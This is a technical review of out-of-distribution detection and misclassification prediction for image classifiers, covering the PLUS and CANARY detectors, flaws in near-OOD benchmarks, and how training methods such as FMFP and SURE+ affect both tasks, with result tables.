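The sparse autoencoder is less essential, since finding each class's directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which picks out the directions of greatest variation, worked better on five of the seven networks. Shin and Kim prefer the autoencoder because its results are steadier. It was never more than 0.93 points behind the best alternative, while PCA was up to 1.91 points behind.

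They tested PLUS with 18 detectors on seven ImageNet networks, using the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets. The table gives some of the AUROCs, in percent. ASH is a detector that removes many of the network's feature values before computing its score.

| Network | Detector | Near, alone | Near, with PLUS | Far, alone | Far, with PLUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | MSP | 73.5 | 78.1 | 86.0 | 88.4 |
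| ViT-B/16 | MDS++ | 79.9 | 81.1 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| ResNet-50 | MSP | 76.0 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 89.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ASH | 78.2 | 81.3 | 95.7 | 95.6 |
| Swin-T | MSP | 76.8 | 80.0 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| Swin-T | MDS++ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 93.7 | 93.0 |

PLUS raised the near-OOD AUROC in all 126 combinations of detector and network, using the same weight of one half throughout. The largest gains were for detectors that had failed without it, such as GradNorm on ViT-B/16, which rose from 39% to 59%. Good detectors gained less. On ViT-B/16, MSP with PLUS is still worse at near-OOD detection than MDS++ without it.

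Combining any two detectors often helps, so Shin and Kim also tested whether PLUS supplies information that existing detectors don't. The best evidence that it does is that adding PLUS to 714 combinations of two detectors raised the near-OOD AUROC every time, by 1.7 to 5.1 points on average, depending on the network.

Two results fit the explanation less well. With MSP on ResNet-50, PLUS helps more on the far sets (4.4 points) than on the near sets (3.3 points), although Shin and Kim designed it for near-OOD images. PLUS is also weak on Textures, where adding it made nine of the 18 detectors on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T worse, though never by more than 1.8 points. Shin and Kim say that pure textures deviate little within the predicted class's directions. But if far-OOD images failed to activate those directions, they should be far from the class mean and have a high z.

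These results cover only OOD detection, so they don't show how PLUS would affect DS-AURC. It might do better there than its AUROC suggests. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, PLUS compares the cat with dogs and may score it as unusual. That would count against PLUS in an OOD test but in its favour in a joint test. But adding z to MSP could also lower the scores of correct predictions on unusual members of a class. Using MSP and z with separate thresholds would be a simple way to find out.

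### CANARY: what MSP already knows

A second score helps only if it finds failures that MSP misses, and a score that performs well on its own may not do that. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim built many feature-based scores for failure prediction from the same few components and measured how useful each component was, first alone and then combined with MSP.

Without MSP, the most useful change was comparing an image only with training images of its predicted class instead of with all training images. This raised the AUROC for finding errors by 5.6 points on ViT-B/16. When combined with MSP, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points on every network tested. The network's last layer is already trained to use the features that separate the classes. An image with features close to those of dogs and far from those of cats will usually have a high MSP for "dog", so measuring those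 distances again adds little.

However, MSP reduces the 768 features of ViT-B/16 to one number, so for any given image, small changes in 767 of the 768 possible directions leave the score almost unchanged. Most of that variation is unrelated to errors. Shin and Kim found that the useful part is how typical the image's remaining features are for its predicted class after the main directions of variation are removed.

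Their detector, CANARY, measures this as follows:

1. Run PCA on the features of correctly classified training images, remove the 512 main directions, and keep the remainder, called the residual.
2. Find the distance from the new image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert both this distance and MSP to percentiles among correctly classified validation images, with higher values for more typical images.
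4. Combine the two percentiles as w × ln(MSP percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(residual percentile), where the weight w comes from ID validation images.

Suppose image A has a percentile of 0.50 for both MSP and the residual, while image B has 0.60 for MSP but 0.05 for the residual. With w = 0.8, A scores −0.69 and B scores −1.01, so B ranks below A despite its higher MSP. With w = 0.95, B scores −0.64 and ranks above A. The chosen weights ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 on the five main networks, so MSP always had most of the weight.

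Removing the main directions seems to matter less than Shin and Kim imply when they write that a detector avoids redundancy with MSP only by removing them. On the Swin-B network, where CANARY helps a lot, varying the number removed from 0 to 512 changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.1 points. Combining the detector with MSP apparently makes the repeated information harmless, and removing it mainly saves storage and computation.

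Shin and Kim tested CANARY on 385 conditions, pairing each of five networks with 77 sets of altered images. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 conditions by excess AURC and in 379 by AUROC. Its largest drop in AUROC was 0.02 points. SIRC with Residual as its second score matched or beat MSP by excess AURC in only 289 conditions, and its AUROC fell by up to 3.9 points.

The next table gives the average AUROC for error detection over the 77 sets, in percent.

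| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.37 | 85.31 | 83.18 |
| MDS | 42.31 | 80.70 | 77.56 |
| SIRC with Residual | 84.71 | 85.33 | 83.17 |
| CANARY | 85.45 | 85.76 | 84.06 |

CANARY is safe but adds less than one point on each of these networks. It is safe partly because its score is 95% MSP and so can't differ much from MSP alone. The evidence is also narrower than the number of conditions suggests, because 375 of the 385 are artificial corruptions such as noise and blur. The gains were larger on some natural changes. With Swin-B, for example, CANARY raised the AUROC from 82.0% to 83.9% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of known classes.

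CANARY helps most where MSP is weak. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differ only in their fine-tuning. The average gain was 0.42 points for the version with the worse MSP and 0.08 points for the other. A user can therefore roughly estimate the benefit from MSP's performance on ordinary validation images.

All 385 conditions use images of known classes, so CANARY's ability to reject images of new classes is untested. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY can't detect an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class. Many near-OOD images probably look like that, if the explanation behind PLUS is right.

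PLUS keeps only the 16 most active directions of a class, while CANARY does nearly the opposite, removing the main directions and using what is left. The two approaches are compatible because a signal that adds little to MSP when ranking ID errors may still help to separate new classes. In the table, MDS has an AUROC below 50% for finding errors on ViT-B/16, yet in the PLUS experiments it separated near-OOD from ID images with an AUROC of 79.0%, against 73.5% for MSP. (The two papers used different trained versions of ViT-B/16.) For the joint task, these results suggest choosing the second score mainly for its ability to detect new classes, since MSP leaves less to gain on ID errors.

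### Whether the near-OOD sets measure nearness

The near-OOD gain depends on the images in the near-OOD sets. ImageNet has two such sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and averaging their results hides a large difference. The table compares MSP with MDS++, using AUROCs from the PLUS experiments.

| OOD set | Group | ViT-B/16, MSP | ViT-B/16, MDS++ | ResNet-50, MSP | ResNet-50, MDS++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
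| SSB-hard | near | 68.9 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 66.4 |
| NINCO | near | 78.1 | 87.2 | 80.0 | 83.0 |
| iNaturalist | far | 88.2 | 96.2 | 88.4 | 94.9 |
| Textures | far | 85.1 | 90.9 | 82.4 | 98.3 |
| OpenImage-O | far | 84.9 | 92.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 |

With ViT-B/16, MDS++ improves on MSP by 9.1 points on NINCO, more than on any far-OOD set. On SSB-hard, it improves by only 3.6 points with ViT-B/16 and does worse than MSP with ResNet-50. The difference between near-OOD and far-OOD results on ImageNet is therefore largely due to SSB-hard. The smaller gain on the near-OOD sets also partly follows from how OpenOOD v1.5 groups the ImageNet sets, which is by difficulty.

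#### Known classes among the OOD images

Images of known classes in an OOD set, the problem behind NINCO, make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose that a share q of the OOD images are really ID images, and that a detector has an AUROC of A on the rest. Its measured AUROC is then

(1 − q) × A + q × 0.5.

If q is 20%, a detector with a true AUROC of 85% has a measured AUROC of 78%, and a true improvement from 80% to 85% is measured as four points instead of five. A second score can't recover the lost points, because it would have to reject images that belong to the classifier's classes.

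*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a different mistake, in which the supposed new class was part of the training data. In a benchmark of scanned documents with memos as the OOD class, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, far worse than chance. The model had trained on memos, and the detector's reference images included them too, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the models, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

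Balachandran turned this into a test for other benchmarks. The test flags an OOD set if a simple classifier with access to the ID and OOD labels separates them almost perfectly, but the best detector without those labels has an AUROC below 65%. In controlled trials, the test detected 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean sets.

Across 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD sets, the test flagged only CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which is one of OpenOOD's two near-OOD sets for CIFAR-100. Balachandran considers that pair intrinsically hard, not leaked, so the small near-OOD gains on CIFAR-100 are more likely to reflect real difficulty than leakage. Because a hard but clean pair can trigger the test, researchers still need to check which classes the model trained on.

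#### Differences that have nothing to do with class

An OOD set can also be too easy. If the ID and OOD images come from different collections, they may differ in lighting, framing or sharpness, and a detector can separate them by those differences rather than by class. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that this hides a safety problem in existing benchmarks.

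They focus mainly on detectors that learn without class labels. They prove that such a detector must fail if the features it needs for its training task are independent of the features that determine the class. For example, a network might learn to recognise different photographs of the same face without learning anything about facial expressions. It could not then tell a new expression from a known one, even if it easily separated faces from house numbers.

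The proof doesn't apply directly to the classifiers in the joint tests, which were all trained or fine-tuned on class labels, but the test that Yang and colleagues propose, Adjacent OOD detection, is useful for these classifiers too. It randomly chooses some classes from one dataset as ID and treats the rest as OOD. Both groups then come from the same source, so a detector has to rely on features related to class. Kim and colleagues' smaller benchmark used a similar split.

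The drawback is that researchers have to train a new classifier on the reduced list of classes. ImageNet-OOD, by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, avoids this by taking its new classes from the wider ImageNet collection. This limits differences in style and lets researchers test the usual 1,000-class networks without retraining them. Max-Logit beat MSP on ImageNet-OOD by only 0.7 points. In the PLUS experiments, Max-Logit's lead over MSP with a ResNet-50 was 0.4 points on the near-OOD sets but 4.3 points on the far-OOD sets. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the far-OOD gain from a second score may come from differences in style. A joint test on ImageNet-OOD with DS-AURC would show how much of the gain remains when the images differ mainly in class.

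## Whether training for one task helps or harms the other

Most of the comparisons so far kept the classifier fixed and changed the score. Changing the training method alters the logits, features and accuracy together, so a method designed for one task can also affect performance on the other. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), Zhu and colleagues found that many popular methods for calibration and OOD detection made misclassification prediction worse. Some newer training methods improve both tasks, although part of the gain comes from higher accuracy.

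### Methods that make errors harder to find

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of predictions with an MSP of 0.8 are correct. Zhu and colleagues tested several training methods meant to improve calibration or OOD detection, including:

- Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- Focal loss, which gives less weight to images that the network already labels confidently.
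- LogitNorm, which scales the logits to a fixed length during training, so that the network can't reduce its loss just by making them larger.
- Outlier Exposure, which also trains on a set of extra images.

The table gives failure-prediction results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with MSP as the score. AURC and excess AURC (AURC minus that of a perfect ranking) are multiplied by 1,000.

| Training | Accuracy | AURC | Excess AURC | AUROC |
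|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.3% | 89.1 | 49.7 | 84.9% |
| Mixup | 75.4% | 87.4 | 53.4 | 84.6% |
| Focal loss | 73.1% | 89.7 | 49.8 | 84.6% |
| LogitNorm | 71.7% | 118.0 | 73.5 | 79.6% |
| Outlier Exposure | 71.2% | 103.1 | 56.8 | 83.8% |

AURC depends on a network's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence scores rank errors below correct predictions. Outlier Exposure raises AURC by 14.0, but half of that comes from the network making more errors. Mixup has a better AURC than ordinary training only because it makes fewer errors, since its excess AURC, which adjusts for accuracy, is worse. LogitNorm mostly harms the ranking. On CIFAR-10, label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the true class to the others, lowered the AUROC from 90.1% to 81.4% with almost no change in accuracy.

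Calibration and ranking can come apart because calibration concerns averages. A network that gave every image a confidence of 0.8 and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence could not identify a single error. Zhu and colleagues express this by splitting the expected loss of a probability estimate into three parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

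Grouping loss arises when a network gives the same confidence to images that it has different chances of labeling correctly. Many calibration methods lower confidence on all images, including easy ones that the network labels correctly, which brings the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions closer together. Focal loss, for example, reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15.0% to 5.7% without improving how well confidence ranked right predictions above wrong ones.

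They attribute the effect of OOD detection training to the mismatch between the two ideal rejection rules. Training a network to separate ID from OOD images treats all ID images as ones to accept, even those the network misclassifies, and so narrows the confidence gap between correct and wrong predictions. Training on extra images need not do this, since OpenMix, which also uses outliers but aims at failure prediction, lowered AURC on the same network from 89.1 to 73.8.

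### Flat minima

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to look for a flat minimum, a setting of the network's weights where small changes barely raise the loss. If a small change in the weights can't flip a correct label, that label probably has a wide margin over the runner-up, so flatness should widen the confidence gap between right and wrong predictions. They also found that late in ordinary training, the AUROC for failure prediction fell while test accuracy kept rising, and that flat minima largely prevented this fall.

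Their method, FMFP, combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first finds the small change in the weights θ that raises the loss L most, approximately

ε = ρ × ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖,

where ρ sets the size of the change. It then updates θ using the gradient at θ + ε, which steers training away from narrow valleys. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the weights from several points late in training.

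With the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, FMFP lowered AURC from 89.1 to 67.1 and excess AURC from 49.7 to 34.6. It also reduced the calibration gap from 15.0% to 2.3%, so calibration and failure prediction do not have to conflict. Zhu and colleagues also prove that flatness limits a classifier's expected error, but a low error rate doesn't guarantee that confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, so the experiments are the stronger evidence.

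The results for OOD detection are less consistent. On CIFAR-10, FMFP raised the AUROC of MSP by 3 to 4 points on all three networks tested. The next table gives the CIFAR-100 results, averaged over six OOD sets.

| Network | MSP, ordinary | MSP, FMFP | Energy, ordinary | Energy, FMFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 74.2% | 72.9% | 76.4% | 80.2% |
| WideResNet | 78.0% | 81.5% | 79.9% | 88.5% |
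| DenseNet | 76.8% | 71.3% | 80.9% | 79.8% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that flat minima also improve OOD detection. On CIFAR-100, their flat-minima method, FMFP, clearly improved it for WideResNet but made both scores worse for DenseNet.

### SURE and SURE+

SURE, a 2024 training method, builds on the same pair of techniques. It adds RegMixup (a form of mixup), a classifier layer based on cosine similarity, and a ranking loss that trains the network to be more confident on images it has labelled correctly more often during training. Li and colleagues tested SURE on both OOD detection and failure prediction, then developed their own version, SURE+.

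The table compares training methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with MSP as the score for both tasks. PixMix repeatedly mixes a training image with texture pictures or altered copies of that image and keeps the original label.

| Training | Accuracy | AURC, ID errors | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3% | 61.6 | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| RegMixup | 79.4% | 51.7 | 81.1% | 76.7% |
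| PixMix | 77.2% | 60.0 | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| CutMix | 77.8% | 68.7 | 77.7% | 76.5% |
| SURE | 80.6% | 44.6 | 79.2% | 74.2% |
| SURE+ | 81.7% | 39.4 | 82.1% | 83.0% |

SURE is much better than ordinary training at failure prediction, but its AUROC on far-OOD images is 5 points lower. RegMixup alone shows the same pattern more weakly, so it may be part of the cause. SURE+ improves on ordinary training in every column.

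SURE+ drops the cosine layer and the ranking loss and keeps or adds four parts:

- RegMixup adds a loss on blended images, κx + (1 − κ)x′, to the usual loss on clean images. The weight κ is random but usually between 0.3 and 0.7, and the network has to divide its probability between the two labels in the same proportion.
- RegPixMix adds a third loss, on PixMix versions of the images.
- F-SAM, a variant of SAM, minimises a mixture of the loss at the current weights and the loss at the perturbed ones, γL(θ) + (1 − γ)L(θ + ε).
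- An exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights replaces SWA. After training, one pass through the training images refreshes the batch-norm statistics, the averages and variances that the network uses to normalise its activations.

Li and colleagues changed SURE into SURE+ one step at a time. The figures below are DS-AURC values multiplied by 1,000, and each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

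| Network | Near-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, MSP and KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, for comparison | 202 | 368 | 335 |
| SURE | 199 | 393 | 340 |
| Remove cosine layer | 188 | 368 | 298 |
| Remove ranking loss | 187 | 352 | 270 |
| Replace SWA with EMA | 185 | 420 | 355 |
| Refresh batch-norm statistics | 184 | 356 | 274 |
| Replace SAM with F-SAM | 182 | 368 | 294 |
| Add RegPixMix (SURE+) | 173 | 314 | 253 |

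They conclude that every component contributes to reliability. With MSP, every step improves the near-OOD result, but two of them make the far-OOD result worse. Switching to EMA raises the far-OOD result from 352 to 420, and refreshing the batch-norm statistics reverses most of that increase, probably because the old statistics no longer fit the averaged weights. Accuracy hardly changed during these two steps, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the problem. F-SAM also worsens the far-OOD result, by 12 with MSP and 20 with KNN. Since the steps are cumulative, the table doesn't show whether SURE+ would do better with plain SAM.

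Adding RegPixMix resolves the conflict between OOD detection and misclassification prediction. In every version of the method without it, the far-OOD AUROC of maximum softmax probability (MSP) was lower than with ordinary training. RegPixMix raised it from 77.2% to 83.0%. However, RegPixMix uses texture pictures in training, and one of the four far-OOD sets consists of textures, so the gain could be smaller on the other three, which contain digits, house numbers and scenes. Li and colleagues report only averages over the four sets, so this can't be checked from their results.

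The two tasks conflicted less on ImageNet with the pretrained DINOv3 network, where SURE already improved both. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SURE+ lowered failure-prediction AURC from 28.3 to 22.5 and raised the far-OOD AUROC of MSP from 90.6% to 92.6%, both smaller gains than on CIFAR-100. The near-OOD AUROC rose from 81.7% to 83.1%, about as much as on CIFAR-100.

The joint results on DINOv3 also depend on the second score. When each network uses its best second score, SURE+ has the lowest far-OOD DS-AURC, at 31.6 compared with 39.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. On near-OOD images, SURE+ scores 144.7 and ordinary fine-tuning 146.4, while PixMix, AugMix (another augmentation method) and RegMixup all do better, at about 140 to 141. Li and colleagues do not report the spread between runs for DINOv3. Refreshing batch-norm statistics changed its far-OOD DS-AURC by 1.5, but vision transformers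 normally have no batch-norm layers to refresh, so this change may reflect noise.

### Better ranking or better accuracy

SURE+ raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7%, which would improve AURC and DS-F1 even if the network got no better at detecting its failures. For failure prediction, the lowest AURC possible at the network's accuracy falls from 27.9 to 18.0, and excess AURC falls from 33.7 to 21.5. Lower error therefore directly accounts for about 45% of the improvement in AURC. Its total share may be higher, because excess AURC also tends to fall as accuracy rises.

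With MSP as the only score, DS-F1 on the near-OOD sets rises from 67.4 with ordinary training to 70.7 with SURE+. Almost all of this gain is what higher accuracy would bring by itself, because accuracy also raises the F1 for accepting every input, from 53.2 to 56.2, and the highest possible F1, from 87.2 to 89.9. Ordinary training gets 42% of the way from its accept-everything F1 to its maximum, and SURE+ gets 43%.

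SURE+ seems to have made far-OOD images easier to reject. On the far-OOD sets, DS-F1 rises from 57.0 to 61.4, and the network moves about four percentage points higher in its range. This holds whether the MNIST set has 10,000 or 70,000 digits.

The accuracy gain is still useful to someone running the classifier, and a joint metric should reward it. But a user who already has an accurate classifier needs to know whether a training method also improves the confidence ranking. PixMix allows a cleaner comparison because its accuracy is almost the same as ordinary training's. It improves AURC by 1.6 and far-OOD AUROC by 1.7 points but lowers near-OOD AUROC by 0.9 points. The AURC gain is smaller than the standard deviation between PixMix runs (2.0), so this comparison shows little effect on failure prediction.

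### The CutMix comparison

Accuracy matters less in the example that Li and colleagues use to introduce their metrics. They trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy loss and another with CutMix. They tested both with MNIST as the OOD set, MSP as the ID score and KLM as the OOD score.

CutMix was better than ordinary training at OOD detection but worse at failure prediction. Ordinary training gave the better DS-F1, and also the better DS-AURC even though CutMix had slightly higher accuracy. The ordinary network also had the higher F1 at most pairs of thresholds, so its lead on DS-F1 didn't depend on one particular pair.

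This comparison covers only one OOD set and one pair of scores. The next table gives results averaged over all four far-OOD sets, using MSP as the ID score throughout. OpenMax is an older method that adds an "unknown" class to the classifier's output.

| OOD score | DS-AURC, ordinary | DS-AURC, CutMix | DS-F1, ordinary | DS-F1, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 367.6 | 427.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| KLM | 351.1 | 390.8 | 57.1 | 55.9 |
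| Gram | 313.1 | 406.7 | 59.2 | 56.0 |
| KNN | 334.7 | 312.5 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| OpenMax | 365.9 | 350.2 | 57.1 | 60.8 |

With KNN or OpenMax, CutMix is better than ordinary training on both metrics. If each network uses its best OOD score, the two networks nearly tie on DS-AURC (313.1 and 312.5), and CutMix leads by 1.6 points on DS-F1. On the near-OOD sets, ordinary training is better with all nine scores tested. A joint metric therefore ranks a network together with a pair of scores, so comparing training methods requires either fixing the pair that the user will deploy or searching for the best pair for each network.

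Whether CutMix improves OOD detection also depends on the score. When MSP is the detector, CutMix has a lower AUROC than ordinary training on both near-OOD and far-OOD images. Its failure-prediction AURC has a standard deviation of 7.1 across runs, about as large as its deficit against ordinary training. The pattern reverses on DINOv3, where CutMix slightly improves failure-prediction AURC (27.9 against 28.3) and worsens far-OOD AUROC (89.1% against 90.6%).

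### Fifty-six ways to train one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) supports this caution with a much larger comparison of 21 OOD detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers. All were ResNet-50 networks, so differences between them came from training rather than size or design. The training methods included data augmentation, contrastive learning (which learns by comparing images), adversarial training (which uses images altered to fool the network) and recipes tuned for high accuracy. Besides the usual near-OOD and far-OOD sets, the tests covered MNIST, clothing pictures and synthetic images that imitate faults such as sensor failures.

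Average OOD detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Adversarially trained networks account for most of the rise, so it says little about ordinary ways of improving a classifier. The decline is weak as a trend, but some recipes did very badly:

| Training | Accuracy | Average OOD AUROC |
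|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (adversarial training with zero alteration) | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The TorchVision 2 training recipe, which was designed for accuracy, produced the most accurate of the 56 networks, but that network was one of the worst at OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more. AugMix improved accuracy without making OOD detection worse.

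The effect of training also depends on the detector. The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone and 7% for the detector alone. ReAct and similar detectors, which rely on particular activation patterns, did best on the original network and often lost much of their advantage on other networks. Gram was steadier, losing an average of 1.7% relative to its result on the original network.

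The same study measured failure prediction for the detectors. These are averages over the 56 networks and all kinds of OOD image:

| Score | Correct against wrong ID | Correct ID against OOD | Wrong ID against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| Gram | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Gram can't separate right predictions from wrong ones at all, but it separates correctly classified images from OOD images nearly as well as MSP does. That makes it a good method to combine with MSP, as Li and colleagues found on CIFAR-100. Gram's poor results in their ImageNet tests may come from the different network or from the code, since Krumpl and colleagues deliberately chose an implementation that follows the original method.

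The table also shows how accuracy affects the AUROC for OOD detection. For a classifier with accuracy a,

AUROC = a × (AUROC for correct ID images) + (1 − a) × (AUROC for wrong ID images).

SURE+ raises accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.3 points. Based on the MSP figures above, that would raise the AUROC by about 1 point even if detection did not improve within either group. The near-OOD AUROC of SURE+ rose by 1.2 points. The estimate is rough because it uses averages from ImageNet networks, but like the DS-F1 calculation, it indicates that accuracy explains most of the near-OOD gain. The far-OOD gain of 3.6 points is too large to explain this way.

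Krumpl and colleagues did not calculate a joint metric, and their main results cover only one network design. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who varied the design as well, found that the ranking of detectors was related to how tightly the network's features cluster by class, even after they controlled for performance on in-distribution images. Different detectors can therefore work best for two classifiers with the same accuracy if training arranged their features differently.
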